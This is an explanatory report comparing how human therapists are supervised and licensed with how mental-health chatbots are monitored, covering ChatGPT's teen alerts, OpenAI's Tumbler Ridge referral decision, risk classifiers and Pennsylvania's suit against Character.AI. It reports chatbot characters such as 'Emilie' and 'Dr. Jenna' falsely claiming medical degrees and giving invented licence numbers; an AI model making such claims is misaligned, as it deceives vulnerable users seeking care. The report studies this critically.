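OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised stronger protections, including alerts to parents. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers at the child-safety group Common Sense Media posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the release. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, they talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but none of the parents' accounts received an alert. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all from accounts with longer conversation histories.

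OpenAI disputed the method. After the tests, it told Common Sense Media that alerts work only once two accounts have been linked for three hours. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), a spokesperson said that most of the testing may have finished before the three hours had passed. Common Sense Media replied that this was true of some accounts but not all. The delay may explain many of the missing alerts, though a parent who links accounts because a child is in immediate trouble would want to know about it. Only OpenAI can check whether the software missed a conversation, a reviewer dismissed it, or the alert was late.

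The same tests measured how often ChatGPT pointed teenagers to help. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis response. Engadget reports that the earlier version of ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of those prompts and the teen version for 23%. Mentions of a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Clinical reviewers thought that much of what the teen version wrote about crises was sound, and a hotline number is not the only good response. Still, the version that OpenAI had designed to be safer gave a hotline number less often, and that change reached every teenager using it at once, while a human therapist's bad habit affects perhaps 30 clients.

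### What nobody at the company follows up

If the divorced man from the earlier example had sent his 30 messages a week to ChatGPT instead of his therapist, OpenAI's software could have scanned all of them and detected that he writes at two in the morning and no longer mentions his sister. Fear of a bad evaluation can also lead a trainee who needs a licence to leave mistakes off the record, and a chatbot has no comparable reason to do so.

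But he has never threatened anyone or mentioned suicide, so OpenAI's published escalation rules would not send his account to a reviewer. Because of its training on emotional reliance, ChatGPT might suggest that he call his sister, but nobody would check the next week whether he had, compare his mood with last month's, or transfer him to someone else. The 170 clinicians advised OpenAI on how replies should look, but none of them is responsible for him as a supervisor would be for a trainee's client.

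Supervisors also judge the therapist, while the reviewers who read flagged accounts mostly judge the user. These reviewers check whether the user broke OpenAI's rules or might hurt someone, and the usual penalty is losing the account. A reviewer may notice that ChatGPT's replies were poor, but correcting them is up to the people who train and test models. When they do, the correction helps far more users than any supervisor could. Internal review is a very good way to see conversations, and its findings can reach the people who can change how ChatGPT behaves.

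Internal review is weak on independence because the reviewers, like the people who train the model, work for the company that sells it. Some clinical supervisors have the same conflict of interest, but a licensing board can discipline a careless supervisor, and no board can discipline an OpenAI reviewer for dismissing a flag. The conflict matters more for a contented, dependent subscriber than for a suicidal teenager, whose death would also be a disaster for the company. Helping the subscriber need the product less would cost the company money, and he is unlikely to complain.

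### How many supervisors a chatbot would need

A company could try to remove these differences by hiring clinicians to supervise its chatbot as they would a trainee. Infobae reports that Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the service. If all of them used it every day, they would spend 24 million hours a day in conversation. At one hour of supervision for every 20 hours with clients, which is half of what California requires for a graduate who sees clients for 20 hours a week, Character.AI would need 1.2 million supervisor hours a day, or 150,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

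This is an upper bound. The 12 million monthly users include people who open the app only twice a month, so the number on a typical day is much lower. The 120-minute average probably describes active days only. Users also spend much of that time on adventure stories, romance and jokes, which need no clinical supervisor. If 25% of monthly users came each day and 5% of their conversation resembled therapy, the company would need 15,000 supervisor hours a day, or about 1,900 supervisors. Both percentages are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each.

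Random sampling would cut the work much further. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including it at least once, whether the app has a million conversations or a billion. Sampling works well for learning how the product behaves, but it does almost nothing for an individual user in trouble, because reviewers are very unlikely to read that user's conversation.

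The alternative is to review only the users who seem to be at greatest risk. If 0.15% of 12 million users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a company would have 18,000 people to review. Spending half an hour on each would take 9,000 hours a week, the work of 225 full-time clinicians, who would cost $22.5 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each. OpenAI could easily afford that. For Character.AI it would have been a huge expense, since the winning bid for its whole platform in the bankruptcy auction was a little over $32 million.

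False alarms make this more expensive. Suppose the software catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk and the software finds 1,350 of them. It also flags 9,985 people who are not at risk, so about 12% of its flags are correct. Reviewers must assess 11,335 people, more than seven times the number at risk. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 figures that it accepts some false positives in order to find enough of the dangerous conversations.

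Choosing cases by risk has the same weakness as letting trainees choose what to discuss. The classifier finds only the kinds of trouble its designers thought of, so the divorced man would not be among the 18,000.

### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

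*OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer the case to the police. Its rule for referrals at the time required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company decided that her messages did not meet it.

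Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company has a system for detecting banned users who return, but that it found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

The software flagged the conversations, and the staff who read them had a stated standard to apply. The process failed at the decision and again afterwards, when the ban gave OpenAI a reason to treat the matter as closed. A therapist who stopped seeing a client because of violent fantasies would still have to think about what the client might do next. It is harder to say whether the threshold was wrong or the staff misapplied it. OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the public or the Canadian government when BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*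 appeared in late February. Lawsuits on behalf of victims (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026) and one by the province (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026) may settle some of this.

O'Leary's letter described looser criteria for referring accounts to the police, which OpenAI had begun developing with outside experts several months earlier. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before staff can call the police. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria, but did not say whether anyone had rechecked old bans when the criteria changed. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Evan Solomon, the minister, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments. Sam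 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

OpenAI now goes to the police more readily. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not say how many it had made in earlier quarters, which countries they concerned, or how many led to charges, so readers can't tell from the number whether its judgement has improved. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, and will choose what goes into it. New safeguards will also let ChatGPT end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information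 for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

Rijo also describes a referral from before July about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or jailed a man over words he never meant to act on. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had calmed him down or encouraged him.

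### The privacy objection

According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI justified its old threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting people too readily raises privacy concerns. Such a visit could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Every false alarm also means that a stranger reads a conversation the user probably believed was private. Under the assumptions above, that would happen to almost 10,000 people in every million.

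People also read conversations when there is no emergency. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that leaked documents and prompts show people reading ChatGPT conversations to help improve the models, and that some of these conversations contain sensitive personal information. Governments can demand conversations too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests. Character.AI's risk scores show another danger, because the company created the file to protect vulnerable users but could later sell it.

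Therapists also break confidentiality in emergencies, but under the psychologists' code they should explain the limits of confidentiality, normally at the start. Few people read a chatbot's privacy policy before telling it that they want to die. If they later learn that such a message might bring the police, some will stop sending them, much as trainees withhold information from supervisors they fear. A user who hides suicidal thoughts won't trigger an alert or be referred to a crisis line.

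The privacy objection is strongest against police referrals, which the user doesn't choose and can't easily undo. It is weaker against Trusted Contact, where the user picks the recipient in advance and no transcript leaves the company. It is weaker still against reading a random sample with the names removed, although people often identify themselves in what they write. A company that takes privacy seriously can therefore still do a lot of review, but mostly to improve the product rather than to rescue a particular person.

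### Chatbots with a clinician in charge

A few products make clinicians responsible for individual users. In the Therabot trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), clinicians could read every message because the trial lasted a few weeks and had a limited number of participants. The staffing figures above show why no mass-market app does the same.

The company Limbic has a form of supervision that might expand. Its product, Unpacked, is an AI voice agent that gives structured treatment based on CBT, by telephone, to people with depression who are covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software approved, describes how it works. Software checks everything the patient says and sends anyone who seems at risk to a human. Otherwise it writes tightly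 limited instructions for a general language model, then checks the model's draft before the patient hears it. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient's treatment. They review sessions and outcomes, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take it over.

Scheduled sessions last 20 minutes, which keeps the workload manageable. If each patient had one a week, a clinician with 60 patients would have 20 hours of conversation to review, about the same as a supervisor with one busy trainee. Patients can also check in at any hour, which would add to the total. These clinicians work for a company that Limbic set up to provide the care, so they depend on its revenue. But a state board can take away their licences, which gives them a personal reason to act on an alert.

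The best evidence on Limbic's software is a randomised study by Rollwage and colleagues (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*. It assigned 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry to one session with a human CBT therapist, a general language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two CBT clinicians then rated transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. On a standard scale of therapists' competence, Limbic's software averaged 4.5 and the general models 3.2. About three-quarters of the sessions with Limbic's software scored higher than 90% of the human sessions.

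This impressive result suggests that much of the quality comes from the software around the language model. The researchers tried four models, and their scores became more alike once Limbic's software controlled them. But the participants had reported no risk of harming themselves, and each had only one session. The ratings measured skill rather than recovery, which calls for caution given the earlier finding that therapists' competence has little relationship to patients' outcomes. The study also did not test whether the clinicians who supervise Unpacked make it safer.

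Clinicians may be needed to check the alarms a chatbot's risk detector raises. Limbic's detector for suicidal thoughts and abuse scored 0.69 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of dangerous messages a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both shares were equal, the detector would miss about three in ten dangerous messages, and about three in ten of its alarms would be false. A detector with the same score could also miss far fewer dangerous messages but raise more false alarms, which would be better where a clinician is available to check them.

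Limbic reduces the danger further by not offering Unpacked to people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, or to frail patients over 80. General assistants and companion apps have no such intake process, so their operators have to deal with these users after the conversation has begun.

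## How licensing boards control who may practise therapy

The clinicians who supervise Limbic's patients answer to state licensing boards, which control entry to a profession and discipline its members. California's Board of Psychology, which oversees more than 20,000 psychologists, publishes detailed figures on its licensing and disciplinary work.

### Getting a licence

A psychologist in California needs a doctorate and at least 3,000 hours of supervised work, according to the California Senate's *Brief Overview of the California Board of Psychology*. Applicants' coursework must cover subjects such as child abuse and suicide risk. They must also pass a national examination and a state test on law and ethics. The board uses their fingerprints to get criminal records from the state justice department and the FBI, and it checks whether another state has disciplined them.

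The national examination stops far more people than the criminal history check. In the 2023–24 fiscal year, 58% of first-time candidates passed. Over about four years, the board rejected two applicants because of their criminal history, both of whom had applied to be supervised associates, a grade below psychologist. Some people with serious convictions probably never apply.

An examination can test whether candidates know that sex with clients is forbidden, but not how they will behave alone with a lonely client 15 years later. Licensed psychologists must complete 36 hours of professional development every two years, and the board audits a sample of them. The justice department also tells the board about arrests. Otherwise, the board normally looks at a psychologist's work only after somebody reports a problem.

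### From complaint to sanction

When the board receives a complaint, its staff first check whether the board has authority over the person and the conduct. They investigate less serious complaints themselves and send allegations such as sexual misconduct or fraud to a separate state investigation division. Psychologists who act as expert reviewers advise whether the treatment fell below the standard of care. For minor violations, the board can send a warning letter or impose a fine of up to $5,000, neither of which counts as formal discipline.

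In a more serious case, the state attorney general's office prepares a formal accusation. The psychologist can settle or ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who proposes a decision that the board may adopt, change or reject. Of the 78 disciplinary cases in the California Board of Psychology's *Sunset Review Report 2025* (2025), 59 ended in a settlement, 14 ended in a judge's proposed decision, and in five the psychologist never responded.

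The mildest formal sanction is a public reprimand. Probation lets a psychologist keep working under conditions, suspension stops the work for a time, and revocation ends it. Boards can also require supervision, and breaking the rules may be the only reason an experienced American therapist gets a supervisor again. California's board often orders a licence revoked but lets the psychologist keep working on probation. Of the disciplinary outcomes that the board's enforcement manager, Phillips (2026), reviewed in *Agenda Item 12 Enforcement Committee Report*, 33.7% were of this kind, 33.3% were surrenders, and only 9% were outright revocations.

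### A prison social worker's case

In 2025, the Maryland State Board of Social Work Examiners revoked a social worker's licence over a boundary violation. She had been the only social worker at a state prison, where a prisoner attended a group she led in late 2021 about the effects of crime on victims. After his release, the two had a sexual relationship and a child.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The board receives a complaint |
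| May 23, 2024 | The social worker admits the relationship to an investigator |
| October 28, 2024 | The board issues charges |
| August 8, 2025 | The board holds a hearing |
| October 14, 2025 | The board revokes her licence |

She argued that the man had never been her client because she was training him to lead the group. But he had signed the client consent form, and in her written evaluation she praised his work on the assignments and did not mention any training. The board decided he was a client. Maryland bans social workers from sexual relationships with former clients no matter how much time has passed, whereas the psychologists' code allows some such relationships after two years.

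The board's guidelines allowed penalties ranging from a reprimand or a $200 fine to revocation of the therapist's licence. The board chose revocation because she had acted deliberately and the client was vulnerable, although she had no earlier violations. The case took about 25 months, even though she admitted the relationship after eight. Her licence was still valid at the hearing.

Boards also punish boundary violations that involve no physical contact. In its *Final Decision and Order*, the Maryland State Board of Professional Counselors and Therapists revoked the licence of a school counsellor who had exchanged flirtatious calls and texts with a boy's father for two months, then taken the boy on as a client without telling her supervisor. The board dismissed a charge based on an alleged sexual relationship but found that she had hidden a conflict of interest. It had to find only that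 the violation was more likely than not, while the California cases against Randy and Rodney's supervisor required clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard.

### How a sanction follows a therapist

Without shared records, a therapist who lost a licence could start again in another state. The California Board of Psychology's *Board Accepts Stipulated Surrender of Licenses* (2026) reports that a psychologist gave up his licence after being accused of sexual behaviour with a patient, to whom he was by then engaged. He had also held licences in Texas and Wisconsin.

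States must report sanctions to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting licensure and certification actions taken by states* (2023). A therapist can't avoid a report by surrendering the licence or leaving the state to end the proceedings. Each report names the person and describes the conduct. States have 30 days to file it, according to the NPDB's *How to Submit a Report*. Hospitals must search the database when a practitioner applies to join the medical staff and every two years afterwards, according to the NPDB's *Hospitals*.

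Federal law does not require any other health care organisation to search the National Practitioner Data Bank, so a therapist in private practice may never face this check. Clients can't search it because the reports are confidential, as MDedge's *What Federal Practitioners Need to Know About the National Practitioner Data Bank* notes. They have to rely on state boards' public records, which can go back decades. In February 2026, the Alabama Board of Examiners in Psychology's *Disciplinary Actions* still named a psychologist who had surrendered a licence in 1989.

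States also exchange records directly. Delaware can discipline a psychologist who fails to tell its board about a sanction elsewhere, and it treats a certified copy of the other state's record as conclusive, according to the statute published by Counsel Stack. States in the compact that lets psychologists practise across state lines must share disciplinary records and significant information from investigations, under the Revised Code of Washington's *Coordinated licensure information system*.

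The board revoked the Maryland counsellor's licence almost eight months after it had expired. The revocation still mattered because, without it, another state or a future employer would see only that she had let her licence lapse.

### How often boards discipline psychologists

The table combines the California Board of Psychology's figures for three fiscal years.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
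|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 1,127 | 1,136 | 1,275 |
| Disciplinary outcomes | 36 | 25 | 19 |
| Revocations and surrenders | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Average days from complaint to discipline | 1,176 | 1,160 | 973 |

The board recorded about one disciplinary outcome for every 44 complaints. That ratio alone doesn't show leniency, because the board closed more than a quarter of complaints without an investigation, some because they concerned people other boards regulate. Each year it disciplined a little over one psychologist in 1,000. If that rate held for a 35-year career and nobody was disciplined twice, about one in 20 would face a sanction.

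Discipline fell by almost half over the three years while complaints rose. Phillips reports a much larger fall, of 98.7% between 2019 and 2024, but this is hard to reconcile with the board's other figures. The board recorded 19 disciplinary outcomes in 2023–24, so a fall that large would mean it disciplined nearly 1,500 people in 2019, more than the number of complaints it receives in a year.

The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) collects disciplinary records from its 66 member boards. It counted 158 actions in 2025, including 12 revocations and 22 suspensions (ASPPB, 2026). The total may rise because some boards report late (ASPPB, *Disciplinary Statistics*). Of the 7,730 actions since 1974, about 14% involved sexual misconduct and 9% involved other dual relationships or boundary violations, though some cases may have involved both. The reasons vary considerably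 from year to year. In 2024 the most common was failure to meet continuing education or competency requirements, while in 2025 negligence and sexual misconduct were the most common.

### Harm that nobody reports

These figures include only the violations that boards found and punished, which may be a small part of those that occurred. A client who texts his therapist at all hours probably wouldn't complain, because he wants her to keep answering. Other professionals rarely report problems either. Licensees and professional groups filed only 11 complaints with California's board in 2023–24.

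A complaint may also fail to lead to enforcement. Phillips estimates that about 40% of complainants don't cooperate with the investigation. Of 501 anonymous complaints, only 0.6% led to enforcement. A client may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but the board can't easily prove what happened in a private session without their evidence.

California partly makes up for this by requiring others to report. Insurers must tell the board about malpractice settlements above $3,000, and courts must report larger judgments. Health care organisations must report when they dismiss someone for a medical disciplinary reason. These rules can alert the board to harm that a client never reported to it, but only after a lawyer or an employer has learned of it.

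### Delay and judgement by peers

Even after improving, California took an average of 973 days to impose discipline, compared with a target of 540 days. The longest wait came before the formal accusation. In 2023–24, investigations that led to a referral for prosecution took 843 days on average, and the period from accusation to discipline averaged 112. Phillips reports that each analyst handles about 120 to 160 complaints at a time.

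Most therapists can keep seeing clients while their cases are pending. The board obtained only one emergency suspension or restraining order in the three years. Several patients complained about one Los Angeles psychologist between October 2020 and October 2023, but the California Board of Psychology did not announce its case against him until December 2025, in *Board Seeks to Revoke or Suspend License of Los Angeles Psychologist* (2025). The board alleges that he sexually exploited patients, but this is not a finding.

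A false accusation can destroy a career, which justifies a careful investigation and a hearing before a board acts, but not a long wait for an overworked analyst to open the file. Delay can also end a case. California's board generally must file an accusation within three years of discovering a violation and within seven years of the violation itself, or ten for sexual misconduct. It has lost 24 cases to these limits since 2020.

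Another criticism is that therapists judge their own colleagues. Psychologists hold five of the nine seats on California's board, and licence renewals provide about 80% of its revenue. Therapists may sympathise too readily with a colleague whose mistake they could imagine making. But people outside the profession would struggle to tell a bad treatment decision from a reasonable one that failed. Both Maryland boards had a member of the profession as chair, and both revoked the licence when they could have issued a reprimand.

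A licensing board has a weaker financial incentive to be biased than a chatbot company does. A California psychologist pays $795 to renew a licence for two years, so the board loses about $400 a year when it revokes one. The board also answers to the legislature, which periodically decides whether to keep it. The board would have closed on January 1, 2026, but legislators extended it to 2030, according to CalMatters (2025).

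### People who need no licence

A licence offers little protection if an unlicensed person can do similar work under another name. From 1958 to 1967, California let unlicensed people practise psychology as long as they didn't call themselves psychologists. The legislature then restricted the work as well as the title because it was concerned about harm to the public.

Licensing doesn't cover everyone who offers therapy or similar help. No American state licenses life coaches, who can discuss a client's relationships and confidence but generally may not diagnose or treat mental disorders. Colorado has allowed some unlicensed psychotherapists to practise if they register with the state. In the United Kingdom, the law doesn't protect the titles "counsellor" and "psychotherapist", so a member expelled by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy can keep using them.

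Boards also have less power over people who illegally practise without a licence, since there is no licence to revoke. In the cases Phillips reviewed, unlicensed practice led to discipline 10.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for gross negligence. California's board can fine unlicensed practitioners, ask a court to stop them, or refer them for prosecution, but it made only seven such referrals from 2020 through 2024. Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot will test how far licensing law applies beyond human practitioners.

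### Whether licensing improves quality

Economists have found little evidence that stricter licensing generally improves services. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, reviewed 12 studies, only two of which linked stricter rules to better quality. Chiara Farronato and colleagues later studied home-improvement services sold through an online platform. They found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

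Licensing has sometimes made care safer. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) that early twentieth-century laws requiring American midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal deaths by several percent. Licensing may help most when many practitioners lack basic training and their mistakes can be fatal.

Most of this research concerns other occupations and tests the rules for entry, so it provides little evidence about whether removing an abusive therapist protects future clients. It does give reason to doubt that a harder examination or a longer apprenticeship would make therapy better. Stricter entry rules also make therapy harder to get if they raise prices or reduce the number of therapists.

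### What depends on having one therapist

A therapist's licence works partly because it belongs to one person. The psychologist who passed the examination is the same person who sees clients ten years later, and a social worker's revocation in Maryland can still count against them in Delaware. A state could create a similar test for software, but the operator might replace the model a month after it passed. A chatbot also has no obvious equivalent of fingerprints or a personal disciplinary record, since its name and model can change overnight.

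Fear of losing a career also gives therapists a reason to refuse an employer's bad instructions. An engineer who makes a companion app more addictive has no licence to lose. A $5,000 fine would worry most therapists but would matter little to a large technology company. When Maryland revoked the social worker's licence, her clients could go to another social worker. Shutting down a popular chatbot would cut off millions of people at once, including those it was helping, so a regulator would be slower to use its strongest sanction against one.

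Other parts of the system can work without an individual practitioner. A state can give chatbot users somewhere to complain, set a written standard, and have someone outside the company judge the evidence. Maryland's investigators had to piece together the relationship from prison records, text messages and interviews, while a chatbot operator could hand over the conversations themselves. The federal data bank already accepts reports on health care organisations and can include the names of their owners and principal officers, so a disciplinary record could stay linked to the people who run a company even if they renamed its product.

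## Using licensing law against chatbots

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. The board relied on the Medical Practice Act, which it would also use against a person posing as a doctor, so it did not need a new law on artificial intelligence.

### The investigator and "Emilie"

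The Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how the case began. A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address and searched for "psychiatry". He picked Emilie from a large number of results. The character was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment.

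When he asked whether Emilie could assess him for medication, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in the United Kingdom. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

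Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. Deleting Emilie would change very little, because the "Therapist" persona described earlier was far more popular and Character.AI's users have created over 18 million characters. The board asked the court to order the company, Character Technologies, to "cease and desist" from the unlawful practice of medicine, according to the National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). The Shapiro Administration, the office of Pennsylvania's governor, said the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

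The statute helps the board in two ways. First, a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. The board also doesn't need evidence from a reluctant client, because the only patient was an investigator with a copy of the conversation. Second, the law covers more than treatment. The law firm Cooley lists four forms of unauthorised practice in Pennsylvania: practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title that implies authority to practise, and otherwise claiming that authority. The board can therefore win on the false credentials alone, without showing that anything Emilie said about depression was wrong.

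### The company's defence

Character.AI responds that Emilie is fictional. In Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*, a spokesperson said that users create the characters for entertainment and roleplaying. Every chat carries a disclaimer that the character is not a real person, and the company warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* summarises the legal argument that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

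This argument has some merit. Novels and television dramas often include invented doctors, and actors aren't prosecuted for playing them. But reliance matters most in a fraud case or a claim for damages, while the question under the Medical Practice Act is whether someone without a licence claimed to have one. The investigator also didn't write as if he were playing a game. He described symptoms and asked whether his doctor was licensed where he lived, as a sensible patient should. The chatbot's reply contradicted the disclaimer on the same screen.

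It is less obvious that the company itself is practising. The petition accuses it of doing so by "allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor. Users write the character descriptions, so Character Technologies can argue that it only hosts other people's stories. But the company's own model generated the replies, including the licence number. The more of the false claim the model generated, the weaker that argument becomes.

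Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI was still pending in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*. The company had filed for bankruptcy, which does not generally prevent a state from seeking an order against unlawful conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that dozens of state attorneys general want any buyer of the business to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers. Removing these characters could achieve what Pennsylvania wants across the whole platform without a court deciding whether a chatbot can practise medicine.

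### Claiming a title and doing the work

Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and I. Glenn Cohen, who write on health law and bioethics, think even a victory under licensing law would have limited value. Their Petrie-Flom Center essay, *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* (2026), distinguishes between claiming to be a licensed professional and doing that professional's work, both of which licensing statutes forbid.

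Violations of the first prohibition are easy to catch, because an investigator can ask a chatbot for its credentials and check the answer against a register. They are also easy for a company to fix, and the essay predicts that cases like Emilie's will become rare as operators train their models to stop claiming licences. Amir and his co-authors accept that this would be a partial success, since the threat of a lawsuit would have ended the worst conduct. But boards would then have only the second prohibition to enforce, which is much harder to apply to a chatbot.

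It is hard to tell when a chatbot is practising therapy, because in mental health the treatment is conversation. Unlicensed surgery is easy to recognise, but a therapist asks questions, listens and suggests other ways of looking at things, as friends also do. With human therapists, an appointment, a session fee and an office usually help to distinguish therapy from ordinary conversation. A chatbot is available all day for a flat price, and people use the same chat window for homework, entertainment and help when they are in despair. A conversation can move from support to assessment to treatment without the user or the company noticing.

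The argument is persuasive for products in the middle of the range but less so for those at the far end. States already have this problem with life coaches, and they still license therapists. A regulator would have better evidence against a chatbot than against a coach, because the operator can retrieve every word. A court would not need a perfect definition of therapy to recognise it in a product that regularly questions users about their symptoms and then names a disorder.

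### Three conversations with one man

The divorced man from the supervision example is depressed and has lost touch with his sister. Suppose he now talks to a companion chatbot that has never claimed to be a therapist.

A man going through a divorce tells a chatbot one night that his flat is too quiet and he can't sleep. The chatbot replies that nights are often the worst part and asks what is keeping him awake. They talk about his old house for 20 minutes. Anyone may offer such comfort without a licence, but it is close to some legal definitions of therapy. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) defines therapeutic communication to include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. This conversation falls outside the definition mainly because it does not take place in a clinical or professional setting.

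The next week he writes that his sister hasn't called because she is sick of him. The chatbot asks what evidence he has, suggests that she may be busy, gets him to write down both explanations, and proposes that he ring her on Sunday. A CBT therapist would do much the same, but self-help books also teach this exercise. Colorado exempts self-help, journaling and goal setting from its new rules, as long as the tool does not treat a mental health disorder. Because he has depression, the exercise could count as treatment for him, even if it would count as self-help for someone without a disorder.

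In the third conversation, the chatbot asks how often he has felt hopeless or slept badly over the past two weeks. It adds up his answers, tells him he has moderate depression, and sets out eight weeks of exercises with a new score every Friday. This is assessment, diagnosis and a treatment plan. Cooley's advice to companies draws roughly the same line, distinguishing general tips on stress from a product that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends a course of treatment.

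A law restricting professional titles would apply to none of the three, since the chatbot never claimed a title. A law against unlicensed practice would probably apply to the third, might apply to the second, and should not apply to the first. That is a reasonable result for a board that wants to prevent unqualified people from diagnosing illness.

This is a poor result for the boundary norms. Only the third conversation includes a way to find out whether he is getting better, so it is the only one in which the chatbot could tell him to stop or to see someone else. The first conversation could go on every night for two years. It is the most likely to make him dependent and the least like the practice of medicine. An operator that wanted to avoid licensing law could remove the questionnaires and keep the late-night companionship.

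### Complaints and tests

In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other advocacy groups sent a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. They accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, another service for making characters, of hosting "therapist" bots that engaged in unlicensed practice and made false claims about credentials and confidentiality.

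The complaint's effect is hard to trace. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into the same two services in August 2025 but had not sued by mid-2026, when Mondaq's *Character Flaw* described the investigation. Pennsylvania's case came almost 11 months after the complaint. When asked what prompted it, a state spokesperson told White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, that the source was confidential. Amir and his co-authors believe that Pennsylvania's medical board was the first to take a chatbot to court under a medical practice act, which would mean that no board did so between the complaint and Pennsylvania's case.

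The boards' inaction is not very surprising, since they have limited staff and mostly handle complaints about their own licensees. Pennsylvania instead created a 12-employee task force, a hotline and an online form called "Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot" in February 2026. By May the public had sent in 18 complaints, which is very few for a technology with this many users. People who enjoy talking to a character have little reason to report it, and those who know it is fictional may see nothing to report. Governor Josh Shapiro said his administration had challenged the department to use the chatbots itself. That appears far more productive than relying on complaints, since an investigator can find a false credential by typing one word into a search box.

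The news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's test on ten popular companion and role-playing services. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reported the results a month after the lawsuit. Characters on five of the services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie, suggested depression as a possible cause of the reporter's symptoms and gave the licence number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

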